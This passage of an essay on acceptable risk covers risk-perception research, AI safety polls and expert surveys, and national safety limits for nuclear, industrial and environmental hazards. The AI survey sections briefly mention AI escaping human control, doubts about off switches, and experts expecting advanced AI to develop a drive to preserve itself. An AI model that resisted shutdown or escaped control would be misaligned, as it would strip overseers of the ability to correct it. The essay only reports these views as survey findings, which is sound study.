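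The restraint that Lewis and colleagues observed offers only modest reassurance about a technology that many laboratories can release. The curse grows with the number of people able to act, and the restraint is most dependable when that number is small. The professionals were also saying what they thought they would do in a scenario, and they might act differently with a career or a company at stake.

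### From players to governments

Most players in the threshold games were students or other people on a university campus, and all of them played with money the experimenters provided. A government, by contrast, answers to voters and industries that may disagree about what to pay. In most of the games, players also put money into a fund, an emphasis Rocha (2019) notes in earlier research on thresholds, whereas many real dangers come from taking too much. In a field experiment on overfishing, 256 Colombian fishers took less from a shared stock when it had a threshold than when it had none, so thresholds don't motivate only students.

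Players also knew far more than people facing a new technology do. They knew that a threshold existed, what range it lay in and that every value in the range was equally likely. Hurlstone and colleagues (2026) note that uncertainty also undermines cooperation when players do not know these probabilities. But in all the threshold games, everyone accepted the experimenters' account of the danger, so the games leave out disputes about whether a threshold exists. Those disputes may be harder to settle than disputes about who should pay.

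Small stakes could make the results too pessimistic. Barrett and Dannenberg's formula implies that players could have sustained cooperation across the whole range from 100 to 200 chips if the loss had been €95 instead of €15. The experimenters could not impose such a loss without making students lose their own money. The same reasoning implies that countries facing extinction might cooperate without knowing exactly where the danger begins, if they agreed that it was real and had little to lose from restraint by comparison. The size of the possible loss would not give a country a reason to hold back if it thought the danger was imaginary.

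## Surveys of what risks people accept

Survey respondents judge real technologies by what they already believe about them, whereas players in a laboratory game have to rely on what the experimenters tell them about the danger. Respondents can also say how much risk they would accept. Before psychologists began asking people this question, one engineer tried to answer it from accident statistics, and the argument over his method still affects how researchers interpret surveys about AI.

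### Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for patterns in the risks Americans already lived with. He assumed that past accident records show how society balances deaths against benefits, and that these preferences last long enough to guide future decisions. He estimated the yearly benefit per person in dollars and the risk of death for several activities, and plotted voluntary and involuntary activities separately.

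Starr suggested that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. He also suggested that the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He thought people might judge other dangers by comparing them with their risk of dying from disease.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got very different curves.

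| Data | Power of the benefit in Starr's work | Power when refitted | Rise in accepted risk if the benefit doubles, after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners' wages | 3 | About 1, after subtracting basic pay | 2 times |
| Voluntary activities | 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities | 3 | About 6, leaving out natural hazards | 64 times |

Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary work from miners' wages and treated only the rest as payment for danger, because a miner in a safe mine would still earn something. This changed the wage result. For involuntary activities, Starr had only four data points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had not estimated a benefit for natural hazards, so their position on the benefit axis was arbitrary.

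The refitted curves also undermine the factor of 1,000. Starr's two curves ran roughly parallel, so one ratio could describe the gap between them, but the refitted curves cross. Each time the benefit doubles, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk shrinks about 18-fold. Otway and Cohen still thought that people accept more risk when they can control or avoid it, but they objected to putting a number on the difference.

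A single assumption could move a data point a long way. Starr estimated the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, based on how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen noted that the entire output of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries came to only about $100 per person. They did not claim that their figure was better, but when a graph has only three or four points, a tenfold change in one can determine the shape of the curve.

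The method has problems that more data would not solve. Accident records show how many people died, but not how dangerous people thought an activity was when they took it up. Car use rose about sevenfold in a period when driving became safer, but personal income also rose about fourfold, so car use may have risen because more people could afford cars. People may also put up with a risk because they know nothing about it or cannot escape it. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and treated that toll as a balance society had struck, though the people living nearby had probably never had a choice.

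Starr qualified his results carefully and regarded counting deaths as only the first phase of a fuller study. Otway and Cohen worried mainly about later readers who quoted his curves as if they were laws of human behaviour.

### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people directly what risks they would accept. They surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, power mowers, handguns and nuclear power. Participants judged either the risks or the benefits of each item, and said how much safer it would have to become to be acceptable, or how much more dangerous it could become and still be acceptable. They also rated each item's risk on nine features, such as whether people face it voluntarily and whether scientists understand it.

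Participants thought most of the current risks were too high. This contradicts Starr's main assumption, that people accept the risks they live with. In the British terms described earlier, participants may tolerate these risks at best. Their ratings of existing risk had little to do with their ratings of benefit, but the level of risk they called acceptable rose with the benefit. Starr may therefore have been right about what people want, even though accident records do not reflect it.

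The nine features also tended to go together. New risks, for example, were usually involuntary and poorly understood. The psychologists could therefore reduce the nine to two dimensions, which predicted well how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit. In later studies with longer lists of hazards, Paul Slovic and others called the two dimensions dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a hazard when they see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair to those exposed. A hazard is unfamiliar when it is new, invisible, slow to do harm or poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear power, for example, scores high on both dimensions.

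Dread helps explain why the public and experts can disagree about a risk even when both know the death toll. In one comparison, the League's members ranked nuclear power the most dangerous of the 30 items, while a group of professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. The professionals' rankings closely followed yearly deaths. Lay people knew roughly which hazards killed the most people in an average year, but they also considered other things, including how bad a disaster could be. Considering this is reasonable for a hazard whose worst year could be far worse than its average one.

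The psychologists' method has its own weaknesses. Members of one civic organisation do not represent the United States, and people can say that power mowers should be safer without having to pay for safer ones. Researchers also usually compared the average ratings of different hazards, which hide disagreement between people. Dread can therefore predict very well which hazards a group fears but explain much less about why one member fears nuclear power and another does not.

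### Worldviews and risk

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people choose which dangers to worry about partly to defend the kind of society they prefer. Egalitarians, who distrust large companies, readily believe that industry is poisoning the environment. Individualists value free markets and suspect that such warnings are an excuse for regulation. People who favour hierarchy tend to trust the officials and experts in charge, and worry more about disorder.

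The legal scholar Dan Kahan tested the idea by using questionnaires to compare people's worldviews with their views on particular risks. In a 2009 experiment, he and his colleagues asked Americans about nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. Without further information, people with different worldviews gave similar answers. After reading the same balanced account of risks and benefits, individualists who favoured hierarchy became more positive, while egalitarians with a strong sense of community became more worried. In a 2012 study of 1,540 Americans, Kahan's team found that the disagreement between these two groups about climate change was sharper among people who were better at science and arithmetic.

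These results suggest that better information will not always narrow disagreement about how likely a harm is. It may do so among specialists who have to test their estimates against data, but members of the public can use the same information to defend the side they already favour.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that worldviews typically explained only about 5% to 10% of the variation in people's perceptions of risk, so knowing someone's worldview only slightly improves a guess about their opinion of a hazard. Kahan's experiments do not contradict this, since he often studied issues that had already become political or could easily become so. Even if their average effect is weak, worldviews can matter a great deal in a dispute where the two political parties side with opposite worldviews.

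Basic questions of AI safety had not become a partisan dispute in the United States by the summer of 2026. A June poll by the AI Policy Institute found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed way to switch off the most powerful systems. Age divided voters far more than party did. In the same poll, 41% of those under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over.

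### Should AI be as safe as flying?

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) is one of the few surveys that have asked the public to choose a safety standard for AI. Its technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). Of 933 Australians, 94% said that AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, compared this standard with experts' forecasts and concluded that AI is at least 4,000 times too dangerous.

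Noetel's article does not show the calculation, but its figures fit a comparison of expected deaths per year. Flying kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times as many is 600,000. That is about how many people would die each year in the article's example of five Dreamliners crashing every day, with about 330 people on each.

The forecasts behind the number probably come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its most accurate forecasters, judged by their past record, put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2.1%, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the arithmetic is roughly

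0.0038 × 8 billion + 0.0175 × 800 million = 44 million expected deaths.

Spread over 75 years, this comes to about 590,000 deaths a year, or 3,900 times the toll from flying. The AI specialists in the same tournament gave 12% and 3%, which works out to about 28,000 times the toll from flying. Noetel reports 30,000 times for AI experts.

The air crash figure in this comparison is a count of people who died, whereas the AI figure is an average over imagined futures, in nearly all of which nobody dies in an AI catastrophe.

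The ratio also depends on how one measures exposure. If AI is expected to kill 600,000 people a year, each person in the world has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying from it each year. Noetel puts the risk of death on a flight at 1 in 30 million, so someone who takes ten flights a year faces a yearly risk of 1 in 3 million. For that traveller, AI would be about 225 times as dangerous as flying. Americans face a higher risk on the roads, where their yearly chance of dying is roughly 1 in 8,500. A campaigner could therefore use the same forecasts to claim that AI is thousands of times too dangerous or that it is safer than driving.

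The forecasts are still not reassuring, because an AI catastrophe would kill many people at once, unlike road accidents. But the factor of 4,000 does not measure how far AI falls short of what Australians asked for. They may not have known the death rate for flying, and many may have been thinking of how regulators treat airlines, with independent inspections and an investigation after every crash. AI developers could adopt all of those practices without reducing the chance of catastrophe to any particular level.

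### What people would give up for safety

The same survey also measured what people would give up to reduce risk. Noetel reports that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Most would even support a 50-year delay. About half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and 20 extra years of life.

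These limits are far stricter than the 33% risk that Nick Bostrom's simple formula allows in return for 20 more years. Half of the Australians refused a 1% risk, even if climate change would be solved as well. Their answers lend some support to Olle Häggström's criticism of Bostrom's approach.

The answers may also reflect an omission from the question, which, as Noetel reports it, doesn't mention the people who would die during the delay. In Bostrom's model, more than a fifth of the people now alive die during a ten-year wait, and superintelligence might have saved all of them. Australians who backed the delay may have doubted that AI could save those people, cared more about later generations, or never thought about the deaths. Commenting on an earlier edition of the survey, *Australians are concerned about AI risks and expect strong government action*, a member of the survey team said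 that people might have answered differently if the trade-offs had been more prominent.

### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, who were mostly given a choice between two policies.

| Option A | Option B | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
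| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

A newspaper could accurately report that either 63% or 21% of voters prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI, lasting until research proves such systems safe. Support for banning local data centres fell by 19 points when the alternative included safeguards, even though the wording of the ban stayed the same. Many voters who chose a ban seem to have been rejecting an unregulated industry rather than the technology.

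The wording probably helped the standards win. The standards option required companies to stop AI from helping anyone make biological weapons or from escaping human control. The option with no regulation left users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. Hardly anyone objects to preventing biological weapons, and the options, as the institute describes them, did not include how much the standards would cost or how long they would delay a useful product. The standards' lead over no regulation is too large to be explained by wording alone, but a government cannot tell from it how strict the standards should be.

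Voters also responded to individual statements, with 86% supporting the off switch and 82% agreeing that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so these figures usually overstate support a little. The statement about control also does not specify what counts as a demonstration, so someone who would accept a 10% chance of failure and someone who would insist on one in a million could both agree with it.

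### Public opinion and the EU's risk categories

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It prohibits systems that pose an unacceptable risk, such as those that threaten fundamental rights in ways no safeguard can fix. High-risk systems must meet mandatory requirements, while developers of minimal-risk systems may follow voluntary codes. In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) examined whether ordinary people would classify AI systems the same way. The team listed 158 uses of AI, had members with legal training classify them under the Act, and narrowed the list to 48. They then asked 1,421 people in Germany, Spain, France and the United States how risky each system was and what the law should do about it.

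People considered all 48 systems moderately risky, whichever category the Act put them in. They wanted all of them regulated but hardly any banned. Answers were similar in all four countries, including the United States, which has no equivalent law. Lima and colleagues conclude that the public might prefer a set of minimum standards for every AI system over the Act's separate tiers.

That reading takes the ratings at face value, but Lima and colleagues acknowledge that lay people may not be able to tell how much the risks of different systems vary. If someone rates a harmless tool and a dangerous one the same, a law that treats them alike would match that person's answers without necessarily protecting anyone better. Requirements also cost respondents nothing in the survey, but a company that had to meet them for every minor product might raise its prices or withdraw the product.

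The European Commission's 2020 consultation had suggested something similar. Of the businesses that replied, 55% agreed that mandatory requirements should apply only to high-risk systems, compared with 39% of citizens. But only 406 citizens answered, and Lima and colleagues criticise the questions for presenting the Commission's approach as the only option. Their study leaves out the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, so it provides little evidence about the frontier systems that people most fear could cause a catastrophe.

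### Experts on where to set limits

Experts are better placed to judge a technical rule, but they have not agreed on one either. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants responded to 98 statements about thresholds, defined in the survey as preset points beyond which developers need further precautions. Some thresholds limit the probability and severity of harm, and others depend on what a system can do or how much computing power was used to train it.

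Most agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should report any breach. They also agreed that the main obstacles are that nobody can reliably estimate the risk and that a company estimating its own risk has an incentive to put it below the threshold.

Respondents disagreed on nearly everything needed to turn these principles into a number. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold, how many to set, or what a company should do after crossing one, apart from disclosing it. They were divided over training compute because it is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Some doubted that thresholds were the right tool, and the survey may have understated this doubt because it asked what thresholds should look like without asking whether governments should use them.

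The survey gave participants nine ways to justify risk thresholds. People's preferences seem to have had the least support, behind options such as expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis. Experts also seem to have ranked the public last among the groups that might advise on thresholds, perhaps because people have trouble with small probabilities. But being able to estimate how likely a harm is doesn't give experts special authority to decide whether the benefit is worth the risk.

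### How far experts disagree about the danger

People who accept the same limit can still disagree about whether to launch a technology if their estimates of the risk differ. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it practically zero. If Yampolskiy is right, a launch would exceed even Bostrom's 97% limit, and if LeCun is right, it would meet the strictest one.

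*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI specialists to find out what explains such differences. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some expect AI to remain a tool that has no goals of its own and that people can turn off if it misbehaves, and they tend to want it soon. Others expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they want developers to slow down.

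The clusters disagree about specific, testable claims. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics gave an average of 2.9 to the statement that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, while safety researchers gave 1.3. Only 35% of all participants agreed with it. American voters want a guaranteed off switch, which many specialists doubt is possible.

The camps still overlap. Field reports that 77% of participants thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have believed both. Someone who puts the danger at 1%, for example, could think it warrants concern and also think that colleagues who say 50% are overstating it.

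Field also found that the specialists who worried least knew least about AI safety research, and suggested that clearer explanations might change their minds. But the link may partly arise because people who fear a danger have more reason to study it. Only ten respondents, about 9% of the sample, were safety researchers, and most of them came from one AI safety fellowship. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and specialists who consider the topic not worth taking seriously were probably less likely to do so.

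### How wording moves the estimates

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the best-known surveys of how likely AI researchers think catastrophe is. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 published researchers, the answers depended on how the question was worded. One group gave a median probability of 5% that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group gave a median probability of 10% that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second figure should have been no higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Describing a particular route to disaster probably made it easier to imagine.

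Critics have also objected that the questions combine extinction with a loss of power, which some people could survive. A researcher who answers 5% may assign nearly all of it to a future in which machines or their owners run the world. Using that 5% in Charles Jones's model of extinction, or in any other calculation that counts deaths, would then overstate the risk. The answers on timing were even less stable. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116, though an occupation is a collection of tasks.

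Field reports that about 40% of the researchers in an AI Impacts survey saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. This is good evidence that serious concern is common in the profession, but it does little to help choose between a 5% and a 10% estimate, the sort of difference that would lead Jones's cautious planner to change course.

Polls of the public have the same problem in a cruder form. Roy Morgan, an Australian polling company, asked 3,543 people whether AI presents a risk of human extinction within twenty years, and 25% said yes, up from 20% in 2023. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could truthfully answer yes, or could dismiss it and answer no. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 65% of people in the same poll held that belief and 35% took the opposite view, with no category for people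 who were unsure. A few months later, Minderoo's *AI attitudes report* (2026) found that 46% of Australians think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. Opinion may have shifted a little in that time, but the gap more likely comes from the difference in the questions.

### Small probabilities and chosen questions

Limits on lethal technologies usually involve risks too small for people to picture. According to *Risk within Reason*, people have great difficulty distinguishing a risk of 1 in 10 million from one that is 100 times larger. HSE's framework depends on that distinction, because it gives the smaller figure for lightning and the larger one for new nuclear power stations. People asked in a survey to choose between the two risks might choose differently if the question stated them as deaths per million or compared them with car journeys.

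People also misjudge common dangers. In a study from the 1970s, students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated the yearly deaths from 41 causes. They thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, although disease killed about 15 times as many. Dramatic deaths that appear in the news come to mind more easily than deaths from strokes. People have no record of past AI catastrophes to correct the impressions they get from films or headlines, which may leave them too worried or not worried enough.

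Whoever pays for a survey can choose which of these impressions to call up. Lima and colleagues note that the Pew Research Center found people around the world more concerned than excited about AI, while a Google study found the opposite. The Minderoo figures come from a campaign for AI safety, and an academic who studies AI risk wrote the article that publicized the Australian survey. They may all have acted honestly, since sponsors tend to ask about what already matters to them, such as the danger of bioweapons or the time a company's writing assistant saves.

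Checking what people say against what they do, as Starr tried to, can work for a risk that individuals can avoid. If someone says that no job is worth a 1 in 10,000 risk of death but then takes one for an extra $500 a year, their choice contradicts their answer and, unlike the answer, exposes them to the risk. In the Australian survey, 57% of respondents named privacy as a reason people do not use AI, and 32% named distrust of the companies that make it. But refusing to use a chatbot does not reduce a person's exposure to a global catastrophe. Nobody can pay to reduce their own share of that risk, so neither wages nor sales can show how much of it people accept.

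## How countries set their own risk limits

Governments often set limits on risks that people can neither refuse nor pay to reduce. These limits show how much risk a country allows from dangers that are not reflected in wages or sales. It is hard to infer from them how much risk people find acceptable, though, because officials also consider the cost of safety, and companies and campaigners press them for laxer or stricter rules.

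### Limits on the chance of death

Naming an acceptable chance of death is awkward for a government. Some people in Britain argued that discussing nuclear risk in public only provoked objections to things that did not bother anyone. The Health and Safety Executive published its figures in 1988 anyway, because many people were plainly worried. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had adopted safety goals in 1986. *Risk assessment in the Netherlands* (Abbas, Stoop and Aebi, 1997) dates the Dutch goals to 1989, when the government added them to its national environmental plan.

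The British limits below come from HSE and the Dutch ones from TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook. EPA, the US environmental regulator, uses the cancer risk range below when it cleans up contaminated land.

| Where the limit applies | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | Guideline for the top of the tolerable band |
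| Britain: death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | Guideline for the top of the tolerable band |
| Britain: death of anyone | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | Guideline; lower risks are broadly acceptable |
| Britain: an accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year for one major site | Guideline |
| US: prompt death of a neighbour in a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | Policy goal |
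| US: death of a neighbour from cancer due to a nuclear plant | 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes | Policy goal |
| US: cancer from contaminated land | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 over a lifetime | Target range |
| Netherlands: death at a given spot near a hazardous site | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | Legal limit for homes |
| Netherlands: an accident that kills n or more | 1 in 1,000, divided by n², a year | Reference value |

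These numbers differ more than they appear to. EPA's range covers a lifetime. Spread over 70 years, it is between 1 in 700,000 and 1 in 70 million a year. Such estimates are also deliberately pessimistic. The Open University explains that when the estimate is one in a million, the true risk is probably lower and could be zero.

The American nuclear safety goals are set relative to the other risks people face. About 1 in 500 Americans dies of cancer each year, so the cancer goal allows a nuclear plant to add an annual risk of roughly 1 in 500,000. Read literally, the accident goal now allows about 50% more risk than it did in 1986, because drug overdoses have raised the accidental death rate. The goals are not regulations, but they have influenced the NRC's decisions about whether to require improvements at existing plants.

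On paper, the Dutch limit for the public is 100 times stricter than the British one. By TU Delft's figures, a lifetime of exposure at the British limit would shorten life expectancy by about 117 days, compared with one day at the Dutch limit. The gap is much smaller in practice, because most British industries keep risks far below HSE's upper limits, which HSE admits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 13,000 farming and forestry workers and about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work.

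HSE also applies stricter figures when a local authority asks about new houses near a chemical plant. It advises against most developments where the yearly risk is above 10 in a million and does not object where it is below 1 in a million, which is close to the Dutch rule. A single regulator can therefore set two limits for the same danger, mostly because refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with making an existing neighbourhood safer.

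American agencies have behaved similarly without announcing it. In 1987 Curtis Travis and colleagues examined 132 federal decisions about substances that might cause cancer. When few people were exposed, the agencies always acted on lifetime risks above about 4 in 1,000. When the whole population was exposed, they always acted on risks above about 3 in 10,000 and never on risks below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the decision depended mainly on cost.

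### Charts of frequency against deaths

Limits on large accidents usually take the form of a line on a societal risk chart, which plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. Engineers plot a curve for a chemical plant, and the plant meets the limit if its whole curve stays below the line. The general formula for the line is

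frequency of N or more deaths ≤ C / N^α,

where C sets its height and α its slope. With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of 2, it must be a hundred times rarer. If both lines start at the same point, they soon separate:

| Deaths in one accident | Slope of 1 | Slope of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
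| 100 or more | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

TU Delft calls the first line risk-neutral because frequency multiplied by deaths is the same at every point on it. The second line treats each death in an accident that kills 100 as ten times as important as each death in an accident that kills 10. Which slope is right depends on whether one disaster with 1,000 victims is worse than 1,000 separate accidents with one victim each, and no measurement of the plant can settle that.

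The Dutch government chose a slope of 2 for industrial sites. At 50 deaths, its line allows one accident in 2.5 million years, while HSE's limit allows one in 5,000 years, or 500 times as many. Much of this gap comes from how HSE set its limit. It studied the danger to people living around the refineries and chemical works at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the results, and ministers decided that the risk, after some improvements, was just tolerable. The British limit is therefore based on the risk politicians would accept from existing plants.

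The Dutch line was also not binding, unlike the limit for individuals. Local authorities could approve a plan that exceeded the line if they gave reasons. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for Dutch local authorities by the Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, reports that an official evaluation found the chart a poor match for how administrators and citizens think about danger. A new planning law, in force since January 2024, replaces the chart with "attention areas", which are zones around a hazardous site where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Planners must consider these areas early, when it is still easy to move a school or specify stronger walls. Authorities must still take the risk to groups into account, but they now start from what could happen instead of how often.

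Dutch policy has treated large floods differently from large industrial accidents. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* notes that the country's older flood standards rested largely on cost-benefit analysis and did not consider loss of life separately. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, the analyses for flood defences count deaths in proportion to their number, while the industrial limits give extra weight to accidents that kill many people.

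One defence of the difference is that people choose to live in a prosperous delta and benefit from doing so, but gain little from a stranger's chemical plant. An advisory committee on flood defences built this into a formula. It multiplied a baseline risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, roughly a young man's chance of dying in traffic, by a factor that ranged from 100 for mountain climbing to 0.01 for a factory, with flooding at 0.1. The committee took its factors from accident statistics, as Starr had done, so the formula mostly reflects past practice.

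Extending these lines to a danger that could kill everyone gives absurd results. The Dutch line would allow an accident with 8 billion deaths about once in 60 billion trillion years. A line with a slope of 1 through HSE's point would allow one in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. No test or accident record could show that a technology met either standard, so a regulator that applied them would have to ban any technology that could conceivably cause human extinction.

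### What governments pay to save a life

A country that had agreed on how much safety is worth would spend about the same to save a year of life wherever it could. To look for this pattern in the United States, Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, collected published estimates for 587 measures, from vaccinations to pollution controls. They adjusted the estimates where they could to make them comparable. The results ranged from measures that saved more money than they cost to measures that cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved.

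| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| All | $42,000 |
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2,800,000 |

In a second study in 1996, Tengs and John Graham examined 185 of the measures. They calculated that the country was spending $21.4 billion a year on them and preventing about 56,700 deaths. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have prevented about 60,200 more deaths.

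These figures support a narrower conclusion than critics of regulation drew when they quoted them, as they often did, as proof of waste. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling pointed out that most of the environmental measures in the second study had never taken effect, so they could not have diverted money from anything. The original study also discounted future years of life at 5% a year. At that rate, a death from cancer 20 years after exposure counts for only 38% as much as a death today, which makes controls on carcinogens look expensive compared with guard rails. Counting only deaths also leaves out illness and damage to wildlife, which many pollution rules exist to prevent.

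The spread is too wide for these objections to explain. John Morrall (2003) reviewed 76 regulations that US agencies had actually issued and found that their cost per life saved still varied by a factor of about a million. A better explanation is that separate agencies write rules under separate laws, some of which restrict how far they may consider cost. Some of the variation may also be deliberate, since people who dread cancer may want to pay more to avoid it, but a preference strong enough to justify a factor of a million would be strange.

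Because of these inconsistencies, inferring a nation's tolerance of risk from one of its rules can be misleading. Americans would seem extraordinarily cautious to someone who looked only at US controls on toxic chemicals, but reckless to someone who looked at the measures the country had failed to fund.

### Whether Europe is more cautious than the United States

Europeans have a reputation for precaution, and the European Union's treaties make the precautionary principle a basis of environmental policy. In its usual form, the principle allows a government to act against a serious danger without waiting for scientific proof. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment endorses a version limited to cost-effective measures. A stronger version would forbid any activity until its supporters showed it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this version defeats itself, because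 a ban can also cause harm, and nobody can show in advance that it will not. This resembles the problem of paralysis that philosophers found in an absolute right against risk.

The principle can affect how countries limit pesticides in drinking water. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) describes how the United States sets a separate limit for each pesticide after studying its toxicity and comparing the limit's costs and health benefits. The EU sets the same limit of 0.1 micrograms per litre, meant to stand in for zero, for almost every pesticide, whether harmless or dangerous. The EU's approach protects people against dangers that toxicologists have missed, but may force water companies to remove harmless traces.

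Single examples like this can make either Europe or the United States look stricter, because each regulates some risks more strictly than the other. To avoid this problem, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues listed almost 3,000 risks and drew 100 at random for *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They judged which side had regulated each risk more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004, and found no significant difference on average over the period. Europe had become modestly stricter relative to the United States since about 1990, but the most common pattern for a single risk was no change in relative strictness.

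Their result is good evidence against the idea that one continent is generally more cautious than the other. It is weaker evidence about the disputes people remember, because a random sample gives an obscure solvent as much weight as nuclear power. Europe could be far stricter on a few prominent technologies without changing the average much. The result is therefore compatible with David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), which concentrated on prominent cases and concluded that Europe had overtaken the United States in strictness since about 1990.

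Clahsen and colleagues note that later work by Wiener's team found that the United States and Europe are cautious about different dangers. The United States has been stricter about fine particles in the air and about blood donors who might carry the human form of mad cow disease, while Europe has been stricter about hormones in beef. A government's attitude to one risk therefore doesn't reliably predict its attitude to another.

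### Nuclear power in Germany and France

Germany and France are neighbours with similar incomes and access to the same research on reactors, yet they made opposite decisions about nuclear power. France had little fuel of its own when oil prices rose in 1973. From 1974 it ordered dozens of reactors, built to a few standard designs, and they came to supply about 70% of its electricity. Germany had plenty of coal, and nuclear power never supplied much more than 30% of its electricity.

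A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to close Germany's reactors gradually. Angela Merkel's government allowed them to run longer in late 2010, then reversed its decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors that year and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

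The Fukushima accident did not make German reactors more dangerous. In May 2011, the government's reactor safety commission reported that they were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure. Merkel also appointed an ethics commission, whose members disagreed about how to judge the danger. Some rejected nuclear power outright because the damage from the worst accident had no clear limit in space or time. Others were willing to weigh its risks against those of other energy sources. Both groups concluded that Germany should leave nuclear power once it had safer ways to generate electricity, and that it could do so within a decade. They agreed on a policy despite disagreeing about how to judge risk, much like the unanimous groups that Philippe Mongin distrusted.

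France kept its reactors running after Fukushima but ordered extra emergency equipment for them. It also came closer to Germany's position than people usually recognize, with a 2015 law that required the nuclear share of electricity to fall to 50% by 2025. The government later postponed the target to 2035, and parliament abolished it in 2023, after energy prices soared.

Closing reactors early also led to deaths. The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if Germany had kept running the reactors it closed after Fukushima. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, which cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths due to air pollution. A government that wanted only to minimise expected deaths would have closed the coal plants first. German voters may have cared more about avoiding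 a catastrophe than a similar number of scattered deaths, the preference that a slope of 2 represents. The dread that psychologists found in surveys would lead to the same choice.

German regulators, like British ones, could not close French reactors, so people in both countries remained exposed to accidents there. The French plant at Fessenheim stood on the Rhine, at the German border, and closed only in 2020, after years of German complaints. Another plant, at Cattenom, is about ten kilometres from Luxembourg and close to Germany.

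### Genetically modified crops

The United States decided in 1986 that its existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests were enough to control genetic engineering. In 1992 its food regulator announced that it would generally treat food from genetically modified (GM) plants like any other food, judging it by its contents rather than the breeding method. More than 90% of the maize and soybeans American farmers now plant are GM.

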